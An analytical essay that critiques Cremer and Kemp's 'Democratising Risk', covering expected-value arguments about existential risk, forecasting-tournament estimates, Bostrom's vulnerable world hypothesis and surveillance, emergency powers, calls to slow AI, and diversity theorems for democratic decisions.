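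Cremer and Kemp treat Bostrom a little unfairly. They attribute to him the claim that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, but omit his qualifier, "One might consequently argue". He also describes his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle. Still, their reading is broadly right, since he lists among his paper's policy implications that a moral case can be made for ranking the reduction of existential risk strictly above every other global public good.

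His calculation also assumes that avoiding catastrophe once secures the whole future. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that such estimates are inflated, first because they neglect the risk that accumulates over later centuries. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six chance of extinction every century. It would then last six more centuries on average. At a billion people per century, getting through this century would save about six billion future lives, not 10¹⁶. A project that reduced only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save 60 lives in expectation, instead of a hundred million.

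Ord could reply that the risk won't stay so high, because humanity might reach lasting safety. If so, this century matters enormously. But the astronomical numbers depend on this prediction about politics and technology over millions of years.

### Tiny probabilities and large prizes

In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. If the wallet is worth a hundred happy days to him, handing it over still maximises his expected value as long as he thinks the chance that the stranger is honest exceeds one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more.

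Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if a large enough prize, however unlikely, can always outweigh a guaranteed good. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have. Cremer and Kemp fear that this reasoning would lead the field to spend heavily on far-fetched dangers, and could even imply that we should sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's cosmic prospects.

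Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid, though. Most of us would accept a slightly lower chance of winning if the prize became vastly larger. If we keep accepting such offers, we eventually give up a near-certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one, and if we refuse at some point, we must explain why that offer was worse than the last one we accepted. Cremer and Kemp accept that there are good reasons to defend fanaticism.

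Many people in the field answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, because they think the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI this century is high enough to justify action by ordinary standards. Cremer and Kemp reply that this evades the general problem and works only if we trust the estimates. Both points seem right, but the defenders' answer applies to most of the field's spending. A one-in-six chance of catastrophe would alarm even people who cared only about those alive today.

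Even when a risk is large, any one person may have little chance of averting it. A donor who gives $1,000 to AI research might reduce the risk by one part in a trillion. Such a donation needn't be fanatical, since a voter, or a taxpayer who funds flood defences, also makes only a tiny difference to a large problem. This defence is much weaker when the danger itself is far-fetched, because everyone's combined efforts would then probably achieve nothing.

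### Where the probabilities come from

Bostrom admits that much of the risk may lie in scenarios whose probability no rigorous method can measure. He defends estimating it anyway with the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether the lion is there, the cave isn't safe for you to enter, even though you have no statistics. Probability in this sense is how strongly a reasonable person should believe something on the available evidence. The example is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a danger because it is hard to quantify, but it doesn't help us choose between an estimate of 1% and one of 20%.

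Cremer and Kemp think that Ord published his one-in-six estimate of existential risk partly to help people understand the scale of the problem, and that readers trust the number more than his method justifies. His estimate for AI, for instance, relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, who may not be well placed to judge whether their technology could destroy humanity. Journalists also often report the one-in-six figure as the risk of extinction, although it includes outcomes that people would survive.

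In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic approach, recruiting 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in relevant fields. From June to October they made and revised forecasts about AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and wrote explanations for one another. The organisers paid bonuses to those who persuaded others or correctly predicted what other participants would say. The bonuses for predicting others' answers gave people an incentive to think carefully about forecasts that nobody can check for decades.

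According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their general outlook affected their answers as well as the evidence about each hazard.

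A commenter on the announcement compared the superforecasters' answers with Ord's.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 | Median superforecaster: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |

Ord's estimates are higher than the superforecasters' partly because he counts more outcomes and a longer period. But those differences alone can't easily explain why his probability is 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pathogens, yet nearly the same for nuclear war.

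The experts weren't an independent check on the field. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51% against 19%). One commenter suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to the possibility.

The form of the question may matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who either had settled views or were used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate a thousandfold.

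In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which checked forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were by then known. It found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

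Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

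The low estimates of AI risk may also have been too low, since people who expect powerful AI later have less reason to fear it this century. But a system that solves olympiad problems is still far from being able to kill everyone. Within the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't yet use the results to choose between 1% and 6%. More questions will resolve in 2030.

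### Is there a better way to set priorities?

A government that can afford either vaccine research or asteroid telescopes, but not both, compares the two risks when it chooses, even if nobody writes down a number. Nobody can criticise estimates that officials don't state. This is the best reason to keep publishing figures like Ord's, and Cremer and Kemp don't really deny it. They call expected value a useful tool in many contexts and ask for a more evidence-based way of ranking risks, but they don't provide one.

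They do suggest that the field could protect itself from Pascal's mugger by ignoring dangers below some threshold of probability or plausibility. But applying a threshold requires the estimates they distrust, and the result depends on how we divide up the dangers. Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and we ignore anything below 0.1%. We would act on AI if we counted it as one risk, but not if we divided it into a hundred equally likely pathways, because each would fall below the threshold.

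The alternative frameworks, which few researchers use, don't replace probabilities either. Avin and colleagues say that a measure that helps against several dangers isn't automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of the dangers still matter. Climate scientists can estimate vulnerability and exposure from frequent floods and heatwaves, but adding these components to an analysis of extinction gives researchers more quantities to guess.

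Critics can show that a method is unreliable without offering a replacement, but funders still have to make decisions in the meantime. They could check how much their choice depends on whose estimates they use. For nuclear war, estimates of the chance of extinction run from the superforecasters' 0.074% to the nuclear specialists' 0.55%, with Ord's in between. That sevenfold range is wide, but narrow enough to be useful. For engineered pathogens, Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' differ by a factor of more than 300, so whether pathogens rank above or below nuclear war depends mostly on whom the funder believes. A funder who trusts neither could start with measures such as sunlight-free food, which would be useful after a war, an eruption or an asteroid impact, and worry less about which is most likely.

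## Could the proposed remedies make catastrophe more likely?

Food that grows without sunlight would do little harm even if no disaster came, but some other remedies researchers have discussed, such as global surveillance, could cause a disaster. Cremer and Kemp consider causing a disaster the worst thing existential-risk studies could do, worse than wasting money on imaginary dangers.

Response risk can outweigh the benefit of a measure that works as intended. Suppose a surveillance system would lower the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic this century from 3% to 1%, but would also create a 4% chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who studied only pandemics would recommend the system, but anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should reject it, because the total risk would rise from 3% to about 5%.

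### Why not stop building dangerous things?

Cremer and Kemp start from the field's own estimates, including a best guess that natural hazards have at most a 0.05% chance of causing human extinction in a century. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe is over 300 times larger, and the astronomer Martin Rees puts the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two. These figures cover different outcomes, but the gap is so large that nearly all the danger must come from human activity, especially new technology. The obvious remedy is not to build the most dangerous technologies.

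Under the techno-utopian approach, stopping the development of dangerous technologies also looks like a disaster, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap, since building the technologies would expose humanity to dangers so great that it may need constant surveillance to survive them.

The techno-utopian definition of existential catastrophe does include some limits on technology, but fewer than "Democratising Risk" suggests. A halt to progress counts only if it is permanent, so a fifty-year moratorium on an engineered virus should appeal to a techno-utopian. So should a permanent ban, if humanity could reach technological maturity without the virus. The difficult case is a technology that transhumanists think we can't do without, such as very advanced AI. They could accept a long delay, but a permanent ban would be a catastrophe by their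 definition.

Ord also claims that ending all further technological development would ensure our destruction by natural risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis of this, and that we could develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without also developing everything else. The low estimate of natural risk supports their reply. At 0.05% per century, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average before a natural hazard killed everyone. Ord is right that a society that never resumed development would probably die out eventually, but it would have a very long time in which to resume it.

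Cremer and Kemp also worry that pursuing techno-utopia could lead nations to fight over space and allow a genetically enhanced elite to rule everybody else. These fears are reasonable, but Cremer and Kemp don't estimate how likely either outcome is, or weigh the risks against benefits such as new medicines.

### Is technological progress inevitable?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course, whatever people decide. Cremer and Kemp think much of the field assumes something like this without defending it. Their main example is Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities. Other writers argue that military and economic competition forces states to build any technology that gives them a strong advantage. Many effective altruists think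 controlling technology is too hard to be a good use of money.

These claims differ in strength. The completion conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive, so somebody could accept it and still try to delay a weapon for centuries. The argument from competition is more discouraging because, if it is right, restraint fails where the danger is greatest. The claim about money is only a prediction about what campaigners can achieve. Cremer and Kemp reply that all three views have the same practical result, since researchers who hold any of them rarely consider stopping a technology. They add that if humanity can't avoid building dangerous machines, the future is already "locked in", which longtermists usually regard as a calamity.

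*Democratising Risk* points out that people used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. It also notes that early industrialists adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were still cheaper to run and more reliable, because they could put the engines in cities full of poor people who needed work. These examples are good evidence that society influences which technologies spread, but we still ended up with glass windows and steam power, as the completion conjecture would predict.

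Cremer and Kemp's best example is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 treaty, usually called the ENMOD Convention, banned hostile uses of environmental modification, and they think it curtailed further research.

The treaty against hostile weather modification is only one case, and perhaps an easy one. If the technique didn't work well, governments gave up very little by banning its hostile use, and the treaty still allows weather research. Biological weapons are a harder test. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Still, most countries never built such weapons, so even an imperfect ban may have made the world safer.

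### Steering or banning

The field's usual alternative to a ban is differential technological development. For example, a government might fund vaccines and disease monitoring first, instead of trying to prevent dangerous pathogens from existing. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, and why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies around the world should be easier than banning some of them.

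Critics complained that Cremer and Kemp hadn't looked very hard for an answer. Below their Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, one commenter noted that they had consulted more than twenty reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and found it hard to believe that none had made the case for differential development. Cremer replied that there was a lack of peer-reviewed evidence for it as a basis for policy, and that nobody expects other papers in the field to answer every possible objection. The commenter responded that the paper should at least have answered the most obvious ones.

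The commenter was right about this. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* at length, and they could have summarised its case for differential development in a paragraph. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, the order matters, because we would like to have the defence before the weapon or as soon as possible afterwards. A delay also gives society time to become better at handling such weapons.

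Suppose a weapon arrives five years before the defence against it, and each unprotected year carries a 10% chance of disaster. The risk over the five years is about 41%. If researchers and funders could shorten the gap to two years, the risk would fall to 19%. A ban on the weapon would be better than shortening the gap only if it had more than about a 54% chance of holding, assuming that a failed ban leaves the five-year gap unchanged.

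Differential development also doesn't require the worldwide coordination that Cremer and Kemp describe, whereas a ban usually works only if nearly everyone obeys it. Bostrom addresses his advice to individual researchers, funders and legislators, who can each decline to work on bioweapons or pay for disease monitoring. But a scientist who refuses to build a weapon won't delay it much if somebody else takes the job.

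The objection about foresight also applies to bans, since we can't ban a technology before we know it is dangerous. Bostrom admits that differential development is a difficult strategic task and can't solve the problem if attack remains permanently easier than defence, and he offers no evidence that anybody has made it work on a large scale. Cremer and Kemp therefore fairly complain that the field adopted the idea on the basis of a plausible argument.

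But the two sides are closer than they seem, and disagree mainly about how often to hold back dangerous technologies. Bostrom says it can make sense to abandon particularly dangerous lines of research, and he would like uranium enrichment to become harder. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to build asteroid defences while leaving more dangerous inventions alone is a strict form of differential development.

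### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't uninvent a technology, and he thinks we have avoided a black ball so far by luck.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and couldn't be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Even if police arrested nearly all of them, the rest could still destroy hundreds of cities.

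Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless we sufficiently leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy the world. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, so the hypothesis covers disasters much smaller than extinction.

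He describes several ways that it could come true.

| Kind of vulnerability | How it leads to devastation | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people will commit it | Extremely effective policing |
| Safe first strike | A state can destroy its rival without retaliation, so each has a reason to attack first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people gain a little from actions that are ruinous in total | Global governance, with each state regulating its citizens |
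| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment has a hidden danger and destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else then runs the experiment |

The surveillance proposal mostly concerns easy nukes. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings and flag suspicious behaviour to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that at about $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

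Bostrom does not recommend building a global surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he says the argument for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to show that there was a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

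But Bostrom also points out that a dangerous discovery might give us only hours or days to react, so we might need to build the surveillance system before we knew of any black ball. He suggests that governments could build the system but at first use it far below its full extent, and concedes that this could make oppression more likely. He also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, and that it wouldn't necessarily have to use fully legitimate means.

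Bostrom's paper gives us a reason to want more surveillance now, but doesn't say how strong that reason is. Assessing response risk requires comparing the harm a surveillance system would prevent with the harm it might cause. If the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and the system would prevent devastation in 80% of those cases, it would reduce the risk by 8 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to produce a permanent tyranny. We should consider building it if that probability is 2%, but plainly not if it is 20%. Bostrom leaves this calculation for another occasion, and Cremer and Kemp don't attempt it either.

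### Did Cremer and Kemp misrepresent Bostrom?

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance and policing, and later call these his "preferred solution". Commenters on their forum post objected that Bostrom had made a conditional argument and discussed its dangers. Cremer replied that it doesn't matter whether Bostrom was speculating, because a paper about the misuse of ideas should consider who reads them and how those readers perceive them. Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of "policy implications" at the start, and had made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece of public interviews.

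The reply also cites the last sentence of Bostrom and van der Merwe's magazine article *How vulnerable is the world?*, in which they tell readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation.

These are good reasons to criticise how Bostrom presented his work, but they don't make the description of his view accurate. The policy box is conditional too. It describes what civilisation would need for a general capacity to deal with black balls, then suggests narrower measures such as background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored providers of synthetic DNA. In their second-to-last paragraph, Bostrom and van der Merwe advise leaders to focus initially on partial solutions like these. They also warn that a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody switched it on.

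One commenter suggested that Cremer and Kemp could have acknowledged Bostrom's caveats and argued that he still took the risks too lightly. That would have been more accurate, and probably more persuasive. Another commenter sided with them, arguing that people in effective altruism too often defend troubling claims as hypothetical while relying on the same kind of philosophy to influence policy. On this view, Bostrom should have either published the paper as philosophy, without a policy box, or discussed the history of totalitarian surveillance in far more depth. A few sentences of warning seem inadequate for a policy article that describes how to watch everyone on Earth.

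Bostrom's defenders sometimes understate his claim as well. One of them, commenting on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, said Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. But Bostrom's abstract makes the broader claim that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much greater powers of policing and global governance.

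The commenters seem to have overlooked a clearer error. Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom considers it "hardly realistic" and extremely costly to discontinue "certain technological developments". The phrase "hardly realistic" matches the magazine article, where Bostrom and van der Merwe apply it to ceasing all technological development. In the journal article, Bostrom defends limited restrictions two sentences after rejecting a general halt. This error matters more than the dispute over his tone because Cremer and Kemp use the quotation as evidence that the approach rules out the sensible middle course.

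Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case when they quote an older argument, from Bostrom in 2002. He argued that if a nation went ahead, outside international control, with technology that could cause extinction (he imagines nanobots that destroy the biosphere), others should treat the decision as an act of aggression that justifies a pre-emptive strike. A government could misuse that argument by exaggerating what its enemy was building.

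Whether anyone will misuse either idea is a separate question. Cremer and Kemp compare Bostrom to Marx, who never intended to justify Stalin's dictatorship, but they don't name a government that has used the Vulnerable World Hypothesis to justify surveillance. Autocrats have long justified surveillance in other ways, though an argument based on human survival might help them win over people who would reject their usual excuses.

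### What happens when governments get emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also argue from history that governments tend to respond to a crisis by seizing power and hiding what they do, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. The nuclear threat led to unprecedented secrecy, which in their view did little to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They add that the routine use of emergency powers helped to end both the Roman Republic and Germany's Weimar Republic.

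To learn whether emergency powers do more harm than good, we need to compare many countries, not just look at the times when things went wrong. According to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020 alone, but those countries did not all become dictatorships.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, examined whether countries cope better with natural disasters if their constitutions give the executive more advantages in an emergency. Governments can't cause an earthquake, so researchers can be fairly sure that the emergency powers didn't produce the disaster. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave, the more people died, even after they allowed for the severity of the disaster.

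This surprised Bjørnskov and Voigt, who think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. Their explanation fits the finding about rights better than the one about deaths, unless officials neglect rescue work while they pursue power.

Cremer and Kemp cite a study by Bjørnskov and Voigt as showing that more people die when an executive uses more emergency provisions, but the study compares the powers that constitutions allow. A government may never use those powers, so the study can't show whether using them kills people. Whatever leads a country to adopt a strong executive might also leave it with worse hospitals or buildings, which could explain the extra deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that presidential democracies save more lives than parliamentary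 ones, which doesn't fit a simple rule that power in one person's hands is dangerous. They describe their paper as a first attempt.

Terrorism is a closer analogy to the threats Bostrom discusses, since the danger comes from people whom the police might catch. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments generally became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency. Countries under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. The measures may fail to prevent attacks, or governments may declare emergencies where they have good reason to expect more violence. *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* reports that governments there are more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks when their constitutions give them more discretion in emergencies.

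There is better evidence that emergency powers threaten rights than that they cause deaths, but neither kind of evidence concerns a danger that could kill everyone. If someone invented a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, the government and the public might both accept repression to survive. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Democratic checks would therefore be least reliable when a government asked for the most power.

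### Calls to slow AI

Cremer and Kemp's paper, first published in 2021, used AI as its main example of a technology that the field wouldn't try to stop. They complained that Ord ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, acknowledged that slowing its development could help, and then recommended research on safe AI instead of a moratorium or a survey of citizens.

That criticism has quickly become outdated. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's own organisations, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* took up the cause, and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI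 companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

The claim that people worried about AI rarely ask how to slow it down is no longer true. But Amodei runs a company that builds the technology, and pacing is much milder than a ban. It is closer to differential development, because it aims to give safety work time to catch up. The letters and the essay show that people can ask for restraint. They don't yet prove, as a sceptic about determinism might argue, that people can choose to restrain a technology, and the most demanding parts of Amodei's plan depend on rivals agreeing.

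A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's forum post raised this problem in reply to the suggestion that nations could stop developing technology. The commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia would hardly give up the advantages of new technology unless some form of global governance assured each of them that the others had stopped too. Yet Cremer and Kemp fear strong global powers. Their preferred remedy therefore has its own response risk, since somebody has to enforce a ban.

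How much enforcement a ban needs depends on the technology. Inspectors can monitor uranium plants without monitoring private homes, and they could probably monitor AI in the same way as long as the most powerful systems need enormous data centres. A ban on something that a graduate student could make at home would need much of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid. Bans are therefore most attractive while a technology is still expensive and difficult to make, but that is also when its dangers are hardest to prove.

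## Would democratic decisions about catastrophe be better ones?

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to have the final say on whether to ban a technology when its dangers are still hard to prove. They also predict that democracies will judge these risks more accurately than a small group of experts and will refuse the most reckless remedies.

Cremer and Kemp, following Landemore, use "democracy" to mean that a large and cognitively diverse group deliberates and votes as equals. A group is cognitively diverse if its members understand the world in different ways, whatever their age or income. Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a matter of degree, so a research institute could become somewhat more democratic by recruiting from more disciplines and letting junior staff argue as equals.

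Their argument that human survival is a shared project is about who has the right to decide, so it could be sound even if the public decided badly. The claims about reasoning and restraint are predictions, so we can ask whether they are likely to be true.

### Hong and Page's theorem

Cremer and Kemp base the claim about reasoning on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, problem solvers take turns improving a solution. When one gets stuck, another tries, and the group stops when nobody can find anything better.

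*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible solutions and three problem solvers. Suppose the solutions are plans for coping with a food shortage, and the solvers are called Ada, Ben and Cleo. The table shows which plan each of them reaches from each starting plan.

| Starting plan | Value of the plan | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
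|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A | B |
| B | 50 | B | C | B |
| C | 75 | D | C | C |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |

Ada is the best individual, averaging 75 against about 69 for each of the others. But if she starts from plan A, she gets only as far as B, and ten people who thought exactly like her would stop there too. If Ben joins her, he can move the plan from B to C, and Ada can then move it to D. The pair always find the best plan, although Ben is the weaker problem solver.

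This is a plausible account of how colleagues help each other, but the proof requires strong conditions:

- Everybody agrees about which plans are better, and no two plans are equally good.
- Nobody ever makes a plan worse.
- No individual always finds the best plan, but whenever the group has reached any other plan, at least one person can improve it.
- There is a single best individual, and any number of copies of that person do no better than one.
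- The groups are large, and we can draw as many copies of each person as we like.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that these conditions leave almost nothing to prove. If the whole group always finds the best plan and the best individual sometimes doesn't, the group obviously does better. She imagines six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws give a random group that almost certainly includes all six. If we throw 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, we almost certainly get fifty copies of the same person. The theorem therefore compares everybody with one individual, so it doesn't help an employer choose fifty recruits from thousands of different applicants.

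Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 did better together than the ten best individual solvers. Thompson reproduced the result but doubted that diversity explained it. When she assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random group. She pointed out that this measure counts how often two solvers differ, so it could just as well be labelled "hostility", and we would then have to conclude that hostility trumps ability. She thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had used for decades to improve their algorithms.

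A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. But it accepts that her point about randomness is valuable to people who defend democracy for its good judgement. Page replied that one of her counterexamples broke a condition in his book, that somebody can always find a better solution. Romaniega looked up the condition and found that its wording is looser than that and doesn't exclude the counterexample.

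A simple model can still help us see how people who get stuck in different places might get each other unstuck. But it is no evidence that real groups meet its conditions, and a small change can reverse the result. Suppose Dan joins the group and judges plans well, except that he thinks C is worse than B. Whenever Ben moves the plan from B to C, Dan may move it back. If a disagreement like this ends the discussion, as it does in Romaniega's version of the model, the group settles for B. Romaniega proves that a very diverse group with one member who makes one such mistake does worse than a more uniform group whose members never make a plan worse. He doesn't think we can draw conclusions about society from his own theorem either. It does cast doubt on Landemore's claim that discussion filters out bad reasoning, so that an uninformed participant will at most delay a good decision. Hong and Page's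 model doesn't test that claim, because nobody in it reasons badly.

The theorem assumes that everybody agrees about what is better, which is especially awkward for Cremer and Kemp because they object to the techno-utopian approach largely on the grounds that people disagree about what a good future would be. A transhumanist and somebody who wants humans to stay as they are would rank plans differently, so the theorem can't show that including both of them leads to the right future. The theorem is more relevant to factual questions, such as how a nuclear war would affect harvests.

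Landemore goes beyond the model to argue that everybody should take part. Nobody can predict which problems a society will face, she argues, so nobody knows whose way of thinking will help, and the easiest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. This is reasonable if the additional people rarely make things worse, but that is the point in dispute. The model better supports Cremer and Kemp's more modest request that a field led by moral philosophers recruit from other disciplines.

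Whether diversity improves decisions depends on what kind of diversity we mean. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field is unrepresentative in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and profession, whereas the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model differ only in how they picture a problem and search for answers. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes several kinds of diversity and warns that confusing them can lead to unjustified inferences. A committee could match the world's population on every item in Cremer and Kemp's list and still approach a problem in only one way, if all its members had taken the same degree. People who have lived very different lives probably notice different things, but how much this helps will depend on the question.

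### When averaging helps

Diversity helps more directly when people estimate a number. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 4, 12 and 17. Their average guess is 11, closer than any of them got individually. To see why, square each person's distance from the truth, which gives 36, 4 and 49, or 29.67 on average. Then square each guess's distance from the group's average of 11, which gives 49, 1 and 36, or 28.67 on average. The group's own squared error is 1, which is exactly the difference:

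squared error of the average guess = average squared error − spread of the guesses

This holds for any set of guesses, so the average guess's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. Landemore inferred that diversity matters as much as ability, because an extra unit of either reduces the group's error equally. Romaniega objects that we can't usually increase the spread without changing anything else. If the person who guessed 17 had said 23, the spread would have more than doubled, to 60.67. But the average squared error would have risen to 69.67, and the group's squared error from 1 to 9. The person who guessed 12 would then have been closer than the group.

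Averaging also works only if some people guess too high and others too low, so adding people who make the same mistake won't help. If the guesses are 14, 15 and 16, the average is 15 and its squared error is 25, almost as large as the members' average squared error.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same problem arises when people vote. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers, one of them correct. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Under these assumptions, adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and less likely in the second.

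| Who votes | Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 independent voters | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 independent voters | 55% | 99.9% |
| 101 independent voters | 45% | 16% |
| 1,001 independent voters | 45% | 0.1% |
| 9 independent experts | 70% | 90% |
| 9 experts who all trust the same model | 70% | 70% |

Condorcet's theorem can support either democratic or expert decisions, depending on how competent the voters are. If a thousand citizens are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, their majority vote can be more reliable than that of nine good experts, but if each is slightly more likely to be wrong, the majority will almost always be wrong. When the experts all trust the same computer model, asking all of them adds little to asking one.

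### Which case fits unprecedented risks?

Nobody knows whether most citizens would be right more than half the time on questions such as whether banning a technology would make extinction less likely. People can learn from experience which politicians break their promises, but they have no experience of extinction. Their errors also seem to point in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, for example, people gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. If a question's wording misleads everybody in the same way, asking more people won't correct the error.

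The experts know more but are less independent, because they belong to a small field, read the same papers and often rely on the same funders. In the institute's forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, so combining their forecasts wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

Experiments on group judgement give mixed evidence. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. Estimating the probability of a pandemic resembles the tasks where diversity helps, but designing a treaty to prevent one is more like the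 complex problems, because nobody can demonstrate in advance that it would work.

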